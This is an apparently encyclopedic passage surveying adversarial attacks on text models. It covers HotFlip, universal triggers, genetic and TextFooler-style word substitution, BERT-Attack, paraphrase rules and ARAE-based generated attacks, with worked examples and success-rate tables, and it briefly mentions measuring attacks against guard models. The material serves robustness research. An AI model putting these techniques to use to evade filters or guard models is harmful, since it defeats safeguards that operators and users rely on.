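# Universal prefix attacks and generated adversarial text in natural language processing

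## What an adversarial attack on a text model is

An adversarial attack on a text model is a search for an input that makes the model give a wrong output. The model under attack, called the target model, is often a classifier, which sorts texts into fixed categories such as spam and legitimate mail. Spammers used a crude form of this attack in the early 2000s, when they misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones to get past filters. The term "adversarial example" came later, from research on images. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Szegedy and colleagues, who altered pictures so slightly that people saw no difference, but image classifiers named the wrong object.

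Researchers then applied the idea to neural networks that process language. Many changed letters or words in an existing text, while some had a second network write the misleading text from scratch. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short sequence of words that misleads a model when placed before almost any input. All of these attacks target a finished model, and the attacker controls only the text that goes in. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these deployment-time attacks and distinguishes them from training-time attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself.

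### One film review

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example. A film-review classifier built on BERT, a text model from Google, labels the review "Great character interaction." as positive. An attack program replaced one word to produce "Gargantuan character interaction.", which the classifier labels as negative. A person would find the adjective odd but would hardly read it as a complaint. The new sentence is an adversarial example because the replacement changed the classifier's label without changing how a person would judge the review.

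A flipped label counts as a successful attack only if the new label is wrong. The same program turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier again switched from positive to negative, but this time the new label was arguably right.

Morris and colleagues propose a definition that excludes such cases. Given a text *x* that the model *F* labels correctly, an altered text *x*′ is a successful adversarial example if *G*(*F*, *x*′) is true, where *G* represents the attacker's goal, and every constraint *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x*′) is also true. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack); with only two labels, these are the same. There are four kinds of constraint: the altered text must keep the original meaning, be grammatical, share enough characters with the original, and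 not make a reader suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist trying to get past a checker needs good grammar, while someone circulating a pirated PDF need not hide the alterations, because the readers already know about them. The paper uses "gargantuan" as an example of violating the last constraint, so it counts as a success only if the attacker doesn't need to avoid suspicion.

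### How a model reads text

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. For each token in its vocabulary, it stores an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) learned in training. It computes its output from the embeddings of the input tokens.

A classifier outputs a probability for each label. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label *y*, usually as −ln *p*(*y*). If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, the loss is about 0.11 for "positive" and 2.30 for "negative". Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss for correct labels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to lower the loss for a wrong label.

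The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding to find which adjustments help. The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number grows. As a small example, suppose a token has the embedding (0.4, −0.2) and the gradient of the loss for "negative" is (−3, 1). A candidate replacement has the embedding (0.6, −0.3), a difference of (0.2, −0.1). Multiplying this difference by the gradient entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.2 × (−3) + (−0.1) × 1 = −0.7, so the swap should lower the loss for "negative" by roughly 0.7. This estimate is dependable only for small steps, and the embeddings of two tokens may be far apart.

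An attacker can shift the brightness of every pixel in an image slightly in the direction of the gradient without visibly changing the image. Yuan and colleagues therefore define the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ that alters the label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. This method does not carry over directly to text, because a slightly shifted token embedding generally does not correspond to any token. The attacker has to switch to a different token, and the reader can see the change. As Morris and colleagues point out, two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. (Character encodings allow a few exceptions, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, but these rely on typography and are not equivalent to a faint change in every pixel.) Attacks on text therefore replace "invisible" with a weaker standard,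 and much of the disagreement in the field is about which standard to use.

One common stand-in is perplexity, which is computed with a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. If the model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is ln 4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. *LBA* (2026), an attack method, uses perplexity under the language model GPT-2 as its fluency score. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes perplexity as the standard proxy for getting past an input filter, though no threshold has become standard for deployed filters. Perplexity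 doesn't measure whether a text kept its meaning, since an altered sentence can be fluent and mean the opposite of the original.

### Three tasks

Three datasets, all from Stanford, recur in the experiments.

Attack experiments on sentiment classification commonly use a two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced the dataset in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 11,855 sentences from film reviews and had three people rate every phrase in them on a scale from very negative to very positive.

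The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) tests inference between a premise and a hypothesis, using 570,152 sentence pairs. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave crowdworkers a photo caption as the premise and asked for one sentence that is definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that is definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

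The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a span, an unbroken run of words in the passage. For example, a model asked what causes precipitation to fall should pick out the word "gravity".

### Three families of attack

| | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | What must stay true |
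|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Changes some letters or words of one given text | A text with a known label, a stock of replacements, and gradients or repeated queries for each new text | A human would still give the edited text its original label |
| Universal trigger | Adds the same tokens to every text | For the search, a sample of texts and usually the gradients of some model; for the use, only the trigger | The added tokens do not themselves change the right label |
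| Generated attack | Has a generative model write a new text | An attack generator, data or instructions to steer it, and usually queries to the target model | The new text deserves the label that the attacker claims for it |

Perturbation attacks are the oldest of these in research on neural text models and the easiest to picture. The "gargantuan" review is an example. Alsmadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation*, sorts attacks by whether they work on characters, words or whole sentences. Misspellings are simple to make, but a spell checker undoes them. Synonyms are harder to catch, but a synonym may not mean the same as the word it replaces. The attacker also has to start again with each text.

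A universal trigger is a sequence of words that works on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to craft a new change for each one. It is called a prefix when placed before the input and a suffix when placed after it. The trigger doesn't need to make sense. One prefix that Wallace and colleagues found for film reviews is "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding a trigger leaves the review itself intact but can still change the correct label. "Amazing" in front of a lukewarm complaint would sway a human too, so Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their search on reviews. The risk is greater in natural language inference, because a negative word at the start of the hypothesis can change what the sentence claims.

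Generated attacks may have no original text to compare against, so similarity measures may not apply. If the attacker asks the attack generator for a positive review, for example, someone has to check that the output is one. The generator is also hard to train because, as Alsmadi explains, gradients do not pass straightforwardly through its output words. Words are discrete, so a slight change in the generator's weights usually alters none of them, and the target model's loss then provides no gradient for improving the generator. Methods of this kind need a way around this problem.

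Some attacks fall between these categories. For example, a translation system's paraphrase of a given sentence is based on an original but may share few words with it. The useful test is whether the attacker makes local changes to existing text or has a model write the text.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker's access to the target model determines which methods they can use. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. NIST's definition also requires full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but the text methods use gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they rely on the interface that ordinary users have. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

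An attacker who sees only outputs may get the model's probabilities or just its label. If the attacker swaps a word and sees the probability of "positive" fall from 0.90 to 0.70, the swap helped. An attacker who gets only the label sees no change until it flips. *LBA* addresses this harder setting, known as hard-label, under a tight limit on the number of queries. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between white-box and black-box attacks. In a gray-box attack, the attacker may, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights, or have data similar to the training data.

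An attacker without access to the target model can also build the attack on their own model and then use it on the target. Success on a model that the attack was not built against is called transfer. Universal triggers suit this approach well. Searching for a trigger requires gradients, but Wallace and colleagues point out that the attacker can take them from a model trained on similar data, and whoever uses the finished trigger needs no access at all.

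### Counting successes

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark of defences, report several measures for each attack. Clean accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly before the attack, and accuracy under attack is the share it labels correctly afterwards. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. They also report the average number of queries per successful attack.

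The two middle measures are easy to confuse because they usually move in opposite directions, but they divide by different totals. Morris and colleagues, like most researchers who edit texts, attack only inputs that the model labels correctly, since there is no point in attacking a text it already mislabels. Ten reviews and two imaginary classifiers can illustrate the difference.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
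|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Flipped by the attack | 6 | 2 |
| Attack success rate | 6 of 8 = 75% | 2 of 4 = 50% |
| Accuracy under attack | 2 of 10 = 20% | 2 of 10 = 20% |

B is less accurate than a coin toss even before an attack, but the last two rows don't show this. The classifiers have the same accuracy under attack, and B's lower attack success rate makes it look more robust. Wang and Lin left generative models such as Llama3-8B out of their benchmark for this reason. Those models did poorly on the clean texts, and a low attack success rate would have made them look more robust than they were.

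When the attack touches only correctly labelled inputs, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate); for A, 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A universal prefix doesn't meet this condition, because it goes in front of all ten reviews. If it corrects one of A's two original errors, accuracy under attack rises to 30%, even though six of the eight correct labels have still flipped. In a targeted attack, accuracy can also fall without the attack succeeding. On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues count a success only if the model returns exactly the span they chose in advance, so any other wrong answer lowers accuracy without raising the success rate.

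These calculations don't account for whether the flipped texts still deserve their original labels. If readers find that two of A's six flipped texts are no longer positive reviews, only four successes remain and the rate falls from 75% to 50%. This check, called label preservation, takes the most work because it needs human judges. *LBA* uses GPT-4o instead and reports how often its label matches the true one, which takes less work but relies on one text model to judge texts designed to mislead another. When people do the judging, Morris and colleagues advise asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, because two sentences that differ by one word can seem "similar" even if that word changes the meaning. A text can also keep its meaning while its correct label changes. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but a classifier that separates modern from early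 modern English should change its answer.

People also disagree about texts that nobody has attacked. In the part of SNLI that Bowman and colleagues had checked, an individual annotator's label matched the consensus 89% of the time. If readers confirm the original label on 89% of attacked pairs, the attack may not have made any labels wrong. Even the clean data would fail a 100% requirement.

When the target model writes text instead of choosing a label, an attack's success can't be measured by whether the model picks the wrong label, so another test is needed. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) counts the responses that a guard model, a second model that screens outputs, still judges safe. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found three kinds of test in use: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model as judge. These tests can disagree about the same response. A response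 with no refusal and no useful content would count as a success in the phrase search but might fail with the language model judge, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

Transfer is also measured by success rate, but on models other than the one used to build the attack. The same survey describes the usual format as a grid of success rates, with the models used to build the attacks along one side and the models attacked along the other. The diagonal shows how well attacks work when the attacker has full access to the target, and the other cells show how well they work when the attacker has none.

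## Changing words and letters in a given text (2016 to 2020)

Early attacks on neural text models used the same approach as attacks on image models. They took an input that the model labeled correctly and changed as little of it as possible. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted existing attack algorithms to recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. They changed few words but did nothing to preserve meaning or grammar, and Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, described the results as incoherent. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers looked for ways to edit a text so that it misled the model but still read like the original.

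An attack that changes words or letters must choose which positions to change, what to put there, and which constraints the result must meet. There are too many combinations to try them all. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out that a text of *W* words with *T* possible replacements for each has (*T* + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions, since each word can stay the same or be replaced in *T* ways. For a 20-word sentence with 8 replacements per word, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The attacks below differ mainly in how they avoid testing most of these versions.

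### HotFlip: choosing a change from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked in the white-box setting, where the gradient can guide the choice of both position and replacement. Their first-order estimate is the product of embedding difference and gradient from the earlier example. With *e* for the current token's embedding, *e*′ for a candidate's and *g* for the gradient, it reads

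change in loss ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*

Suppose the current token lies at (0, 0), the gradient of the loss for the wrong label is (−3, 0), and the vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

| Candidate | *e*′ − *e* | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 × (−3) + 0.7 × 0 = −2.1 |
| b | (1, 0) | 1 × (−3) + 0 × 0 = −3 |
| c | (0, 1) | 0 × (−3) + 1 × 0 = 0 |

The attacker wants the loss for the wrong label to fall, so b wins with −3. All three candidates lie about equally far from the current token, and only the direction of the step separates them. (Ebrahimi and colleagues use the opposite sign: they look for the largest increase in the loss for the true label. With two labels, both versions rank the candidates in the same order.)

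Their own formula represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that character and a 0 in the entry for every other symbol in the alphabet. Replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1 from one entry to another, so the estimated change is the gradient's entry for "P" minus its entry for "d". If the model looks up embeddings in a table, this gives the same number as the formula above.

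With this estimate, the attacker can score every replacement at every position by running the model forward once and computing the gradient once. To get exact losses, the attacker would have to run the model on every altered text, which takes about 14,000 runs for a single change to a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols. Wallace and colleagues later averaged the same gradient over a batch of texts to find universal triggers.

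To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the 10 partly edited texts with the highest sum of estimated gains, recomputes the gradient for each, extends them by one more change and again keeps the best 10. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because every later character in the word shifts by one place. It can change at most 10% of the characters, and a changed word must not be in the vocabulary, so that the attack produces visible typos rather than other real words.

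The attack targeted a character-level classifier that sorts articles from the standard AG's News dataset into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article on Soweto's 100th birthday changed the prediction from "World" (57% probability) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). The classifier's accuracy on clean articles was 91.7%, and flips alone succeeded in 98.2% of attacks. If that rate covers only articles that the classifier first labelled correctly, accuracy under attack was about 1.7%. The full attack, which also inserted and deleted characters, changed 4.18% of the characters on average. The computation it needs grows with the beam width times the number of changes, so five changes with a beam width of 10 take about 50 forward passes and 50 gradient computations.

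Changing one letter can have a large effect on a character-level model because the model computes a new representation for any string, and that representation can be close to that of an unrelated word. For "loral", a misspelling of "local", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral". A word-level model instead treats every unknown string as the same "unknown" token.

HotFlip did far worse on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (this measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction). They also barred changes to very common words such as "the", and swaps between forms of the same word. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, one or two such changes misled the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. For example, changing "good"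 to "terrific" in a negative review flipped the label to positive. Later word-level attacks succeeded much more often, partly because they changed more words and partly because they used other sources of candidate words.

### A genetic search without gradients

Alzantot and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who sees the target model's probabilities. Their attack repeats a routine that changes one word:

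1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Take its 8 nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings and drop any that lie further away than 0.5. The table has gone through counter-fitting, an adjustment that makes near neighbours synonyms.
3. Keep the 4 candidates that a language model rates most probable in the surrounding sentence.
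4. Query the target model with each and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

The search makes 60 variants by applying this routine to the original text 60 times, and scores each by the probability of the wrong label. If the best variant gets that label, the search stops. Otherwise, the next generation consists of the best variant, unchanged, and 59 new ones. To make a new variant, the program draws two existing ones at random, favoring high scores, takes each word at random from one or the other, and runs the one-word routine on the result. The attack counts as a failure if it has not succeeded after 20 generations, or if it has changed more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% of those in an SNLI hypothesis.

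On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, the attack targeted a recurrent network with 90% accuracy. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews that the network had labelled correctly, which would leave an accuracy of about 2.7%, and it changed 14.7% of the words. Applying the one-word routine greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words, so combining variants helps. On SNLI, the target's accuracy was 83%, and the attack succeeded on 70% of the pairs, with 23% of the words changed. Hypotheses in SNLI average nine words, so the 25% limit allows about two replacements. In "A runner wants to head for the finish line", replacing only "runner" with "racer" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction.

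A search that runs to the end tests 4 × 60 × 20 = 4,800 replacements, in addition to the queries that score the variants. Alzantot and colleagues report running times of 43.5 seconds per review and 5 seconds per SNLI pair, but they don't report query counts. The counts come from a later comparison, described below.

### Ranking the words first

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the random choice of words with a ranking. Its attack, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the model correctly labels a review "negative" with probability 0.95 and deleting "terrible" lowers this to 0.55, the word's importance is 0.40. If the deletion flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance. It then removes very common words from the ranking and works through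 the rest, starting with the most important.

For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and discards those with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector. It then discards candidates that fall below a set similarity. If any of the remaining candidates change the predicted label, TextFooler chooses the one among them with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if TextFooler runs out of words before the label changes.

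The sentence filter removes some odd candidates. In "a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "mise" when the filter was off and with "spot" when it was on. Removing the filter also made the attack stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 6.2% instead of 11.5%. Some bad replacements passed the filter, such as "testify the ransom money" for "shows the ransom money" in an SNLI sentence. Jin and colleagues also warn that changes such as "kid" to "girl" can turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, which would make the model's new answer correct.

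TextFooler takes all its synonyms from a fixed table, so a word has the same candidates in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes them from BERT, which was originally trained to fill in masked words. It ranks words similarly, but masks each word instead of deleting it and uses the attacked model's raw score for the correct label instead of the probability. It can change only a set percentage of the top-ranked words.

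BERT-Attack finds candidate replacements by giving BERT the whole sentence, unmasked, and taking the most probable words at each position. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT might just as readily propose "dog", so leaving the word visible keeps the candidates closer to its meaning. One run of BERT supplies the candidates for every position. When BERT's tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces, the attack combines candidates for the pieces and ranks the combinations by perplexity. It filters out very common words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms, because BERT rates "good" and "bad" as equally likely in many places. The attack stops at the first candidate that flips the label. If none does, it keeps the most damaging one and moves to the next word. Li and colleagues also set a sentence similarity threshold to remove results that differed too much from the original. In one successful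 attack, changing "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" made the target model classify a positive film review as negative.

### Better search or easier constraints?

Li and colleagues compared the three black-box attacks on versions of BERT trained for each task. They ran the genetic attack on only 50 IMDB reviews because it required so much computation.

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
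|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | Genetic search | not given | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News | Genetic search | not given | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| | TextFooler | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | BERT-Attack | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI hypotheses | Genetic search | not given | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 |
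| | TextFooler | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| | BERT-Attack | 89.4% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |

BERT-Attack needs the fewest queries and generally changes the fewest words, though TextFooler does more damage on SNLI. An IMDB review averages 215 words, so 4.4% is nine or ten of them. The running times differ even more than the queries: 16 seconds per review for BERT-Attack, 42 for TextFooler and 2,582, or 43 minutes, for the genetic search. (The much shorter time that Alzantot and colleagues measured was for a small recurrent network and reviews cut to 100 words.)

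Yoo and colleagues argue that the success of newer attacks doesn't show that their search methods were better, because each attack also used its own candidate replacements and constraints. A looser constraint leaves more altered texts to choose from, so any search will succeed more often. They therefore compared several search methods on the same candidates and under the same constraints, using *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that splits a published attack into interchangeable parts such as the search method, the source of replacements and the list of constraints.

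Yoo and colleagues compared search methods for attacking BERT on Yelp business reviews, first taking candidate replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. Ranking words by deletion, as TextFooler does, succeeded in 33.7% of attacks with an average of 189 queries. The genetic search succeeded in 37.6% with 5,098 queries, and particle swarm optimization, another population search, had the highest rate, 47.2%, with 20,279. When they instead took candidates from HowNet, a hand-built dictionary of word meanings, and dropped the embedding similarity test, the deletion ranking succeeded in 91.9% of attacks. Changing the candidates and constraints thus raised its success rate by 58 points, while changing the search method had made a difference of less than 14. A high success rate may therefore reflect a loose definition of a synonym more than an effective search.

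Yoo and colleagues also found a smaller benefit from ranking words than Jin and colleagues had. In Jin's test on short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% when the attack picked words at random and 11.5% when it ranked them, with the same share of words changed. In Yoo's Yelp test with embedding neighbours, 29.9% of attacks succeeded with a random order and 33.7% with deletion ranking. The results probably differ because Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it had tried every word. In that case, ranking helps mostly by finding a successful edit with fewer changes.

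Researchers have kept developing these methods. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, another genetic attack that replaces words, and describes several related attacks from the intervening years. One of them, CLARE, uses a masked language model to replace, insert and merge words.

### Rules that cover many texts

All of these attacks start over with each text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for edits that could be reused. They wanted to help developers find faults, and their method needed only the target model's outputs.

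They first made paraphrases by translating each sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English. The translation models give each paraphrase *x*′ of a sentence *x* a probability *P*(*x*′|*x*), but a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide its probability among them, so a low value need not mean a bad paraphrase. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

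*S*(*x*, *x*′) = min(1, *P*(*x*′|*x*) / *P*(*x*|*x*))

They keep paraphrases that score above a threshold, which they set with the help of crowdworkers, and that change the model's answer.

Next they turn each successful paraphrase into candidate rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the rule might be "What → Which", "What color → Which color" or "What + noun → Which + noun". The first rule also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", so it fails a filter that requires at least 90% of a rule's results to keep the meaning. A greedy procedure then selects from the remaining rules, repeatedly adding the one that causes the most new errors, weighted by similarity. For this kind of problem, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Finally, a person accepts or rejects each rule.

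Some of the rules change only a single word or punctuation mark. Doubling the question mark changed 3% of a reading-comprehension model's correct answers to wrong ones. The model answered "1,230 km" to "How long is the Rhine?" but "more than 1,050,000" to "How long is the Rhine??". Replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct labels to wrong ones, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%.

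Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules for two models. The experts' rules flipped 3.0% of the correct answers from a model that answers questions about pictures and 3.3% of those from a sentiment classifier. The automatic rules that the same experts accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, respectively. The human check was necessary because the experts accepted, on average, only 8.7 of the 20 rules proposed for picture questions. One rejected rule changed "are" to "is" regardless of the subject.

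A replacement rule is easy to reuse, but it applies only to texts that contain its words. "Color → colour", for example, cannot change a question that doesn't contain the word "color". Many texts that do contain a rule's words also keep their label after the change. For both reasons, even a full set of rules left more than 85% of the correct answers unchanged.

### What researchers believed by 2020

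By 2020, the usual view was that replacing words could cut strong classifiers' accuracy to nearly zero without people noticing much. In a January 2021 survey of the field, Alsmadi judged word-level attacks less noticeable to people than character-level ones.

Evidence on how people perceived the altered texts came mostly from small studies by the attacks' inventors. In Alzantot and colleagues' test, 92.3% of responses to altered reviews matched the original label. Participants rated the difference between original and altered texts at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), which the researchers call small, though it is close to the midpoint of 2.5. For TextFooler, human labels for original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on film reviews but only 85% on SNLI. For BERT-Attack, human judges correctly labelled 91% of original IMDB reviews and 85% of altered ones.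 On MultiNLI, a more varied inference dataset, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues suggest that the premise and hypothesis share many words, so changing them makes the pair hard to judge. This explanation implies that some of the attack's successes on MultiNLI were on pairs whose label people could no longer recover. Later re-tests with human raters produced less favourable results for these attacks.

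A clearer drawback was that each text needed its own search. Even at 454 queries per review, BERT-Attack would need 454,000 queries for a thousand reviews, a volume an operator might notice. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who edited film reviews by hand flipped the label about half the time and used only 10.9 queries on average, but they also had to start again with each review. The finished edits did not transfer well to other models either. When Jin and colleagues tested two other classifiers on the altered IMDB reviews that had misled BERT, the classifiers labelled 84% and 85% of them correctly. Transfer was better on SNLI, where the other models labelled 55% to 58% correctly.

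The other limit is that an edited text stays close to the original. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) argues that word replacement can produce only variants of existing texts, so it can demonstrate an attack but does not make large-scale attacks possible. An attacker who wants ten thousand different misleading reviews needs ten thousand real ones and a separate search for each.

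## Adversarial sentences from generative networks (2017 to 2020)

From 2017, researchers tried to overcome the limits of word replacement by having a neural network write the whole sentence. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) argued that earlier attacks produced inputs that a classifier was unlikely to receive in use, so its errors on them explained little about its normal behaviour. They added that edits to text often broke the grammar or needed a person to repair them.

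One proposal was to search among latent vectors instead of words. A latent vector is the list of numbers from which a generative network produces a sentence. An attacker can shift this vector slightly in any direction, as with pixels but not with words, and the network will turn the result into a sentence too. If the network produces only plausible sentences, every candidate in the search is plausible. If nearby vectors produce sentences with similar meanings, a small shift should also keep the text close to the original. How well these two conditions hold depends on the network and its training.

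### From a sentence to a vector and back

The simplest network of this kind is an autoencoder. An encoder turns a sentence *x* into a vector *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into a sentence. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, −ln *p*(*x*|*z*), which is small when the decoder gives the original words a high probability. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017; a different Zhao) note in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* that autoencoders often learn to copy their input without giving the latent space, the space of these vectors, any structure. A vector that lies between those of two good sentences may then decode to gibberish.

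A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to prevent this. For each number in the latent vector, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. The model draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and decodes

*z* = μ + σε

If μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.1, the decoder receives values mostly between 0.6 and 1.0 and has to reconstruct the same sentence from all of them, so neighbouring vectors come to have similar meanings. A second term in the loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the standard normal, which keeps the vectors of all sentences in one region around zero. After training, decoding a vector drawn from the standard normal distribution produces a new sentence.

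VAEs are hard to train on text. A decoder that generates one word at a time can predict the next word fairly well from the words before it, and the KL term is lowest when the latent vector carries no information about the sentence. Training can therefore end with a decoder that does not use the vector. Zhao, Kim and colleagues observed this when they trained a VAE on text.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) instead trains two networks: a generator that turns random noise into samples, and a critic, or discriminator, that scores them. Training alternates between adjusting the critic to score real data above generated data and adjusting the generator to raise the scores of its samples. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to attacking a classifier. With images, the gradient of the critic's score reaches the generator through the pixels, but with sentences the choice of words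 blocks it.

The adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE) avoids the block by holding the contest between vectors instead of sentences. An encoder produces vectors, called codes, from real sentences, while a generator produces artificial codes from noise. Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reconstruct real sentences.
2. Adjust the critic to score the codes of real sentences above the generator's codes.
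3. Adjust the encoder and the generator to close that gap.

To write a new sentence, the model draws noise, turns it into a code with the generator and decodes it.

Adversarial training made ARAE's latent space smoother but its reconstruction of sentences less exact. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues scrambled "A woman wearing sunglasses" into "A woman sunglasses wearing", ARAE restored the original, while an ordinary autoencoder returned "A woman sunglasses wearing sunglasses". After a similar scramble of "Pets galloping down the street", ARAE produced "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine", which is grammatical but adds a detail absent from the original. With four word swaps, ARAE recovered the original sentence better, with an average loss of 7.47 against 9.97 for the ordinary autoencoder. With no swaps, it did worse, with a loss of 2.19 against 1.06. An attack built on ARAE may therefore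 lose some of the source sentence before the attacker changes its latent code.

### The nearest adversarial sentence

Zhao, Dua and Singh built their text attack on ARAE, whose generator turns a noise vector into a sentence. Because an attacker starts with a sentence, they trained another network, the inverter *I*, to estimate the noise vector that would produce a given sentence *x*. They trained it both to make the sentence regenerated from *I*(*x*) match *x* and to make its vectors follow the same distribution as the noise used to train the generator. In the text version, the encoder's code has 300 numbers and the noise vector has 100. The training data were SNLI sentences of up to ten words.

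Let *G* stand for the full route from noise vector to sentence, and *f* for the target model. The attacker looks for

*z*\* = the vector *z̃* with the smallest ‖*z̃* − *I*(*x*)‖ such that *f*(*G*(*z̃*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)

and the adversarial sentence is *x*\* = *G*(*z*\*). In words, it is the sentence whose vector lies closest to that of the original among all those that change the target model's prediction. The attacker needs neither gradients nor the correct label, only the target model's answers. But nothing in the definition checks whether the new sentence still deserves the old answer.

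The simpler of two search methods starts at *I*(*x*) and works outwards in rings 0.01 wide. In each ring it draws 100 random vectors, decodes them into sentences and sends these to the target model. It stops at the first ring in which a prediction changes and returns the successful sentence whose vector is closest to *I*(*x*). If that vector is 0.26 away, the search takes 26 rings and 2,600 queries.

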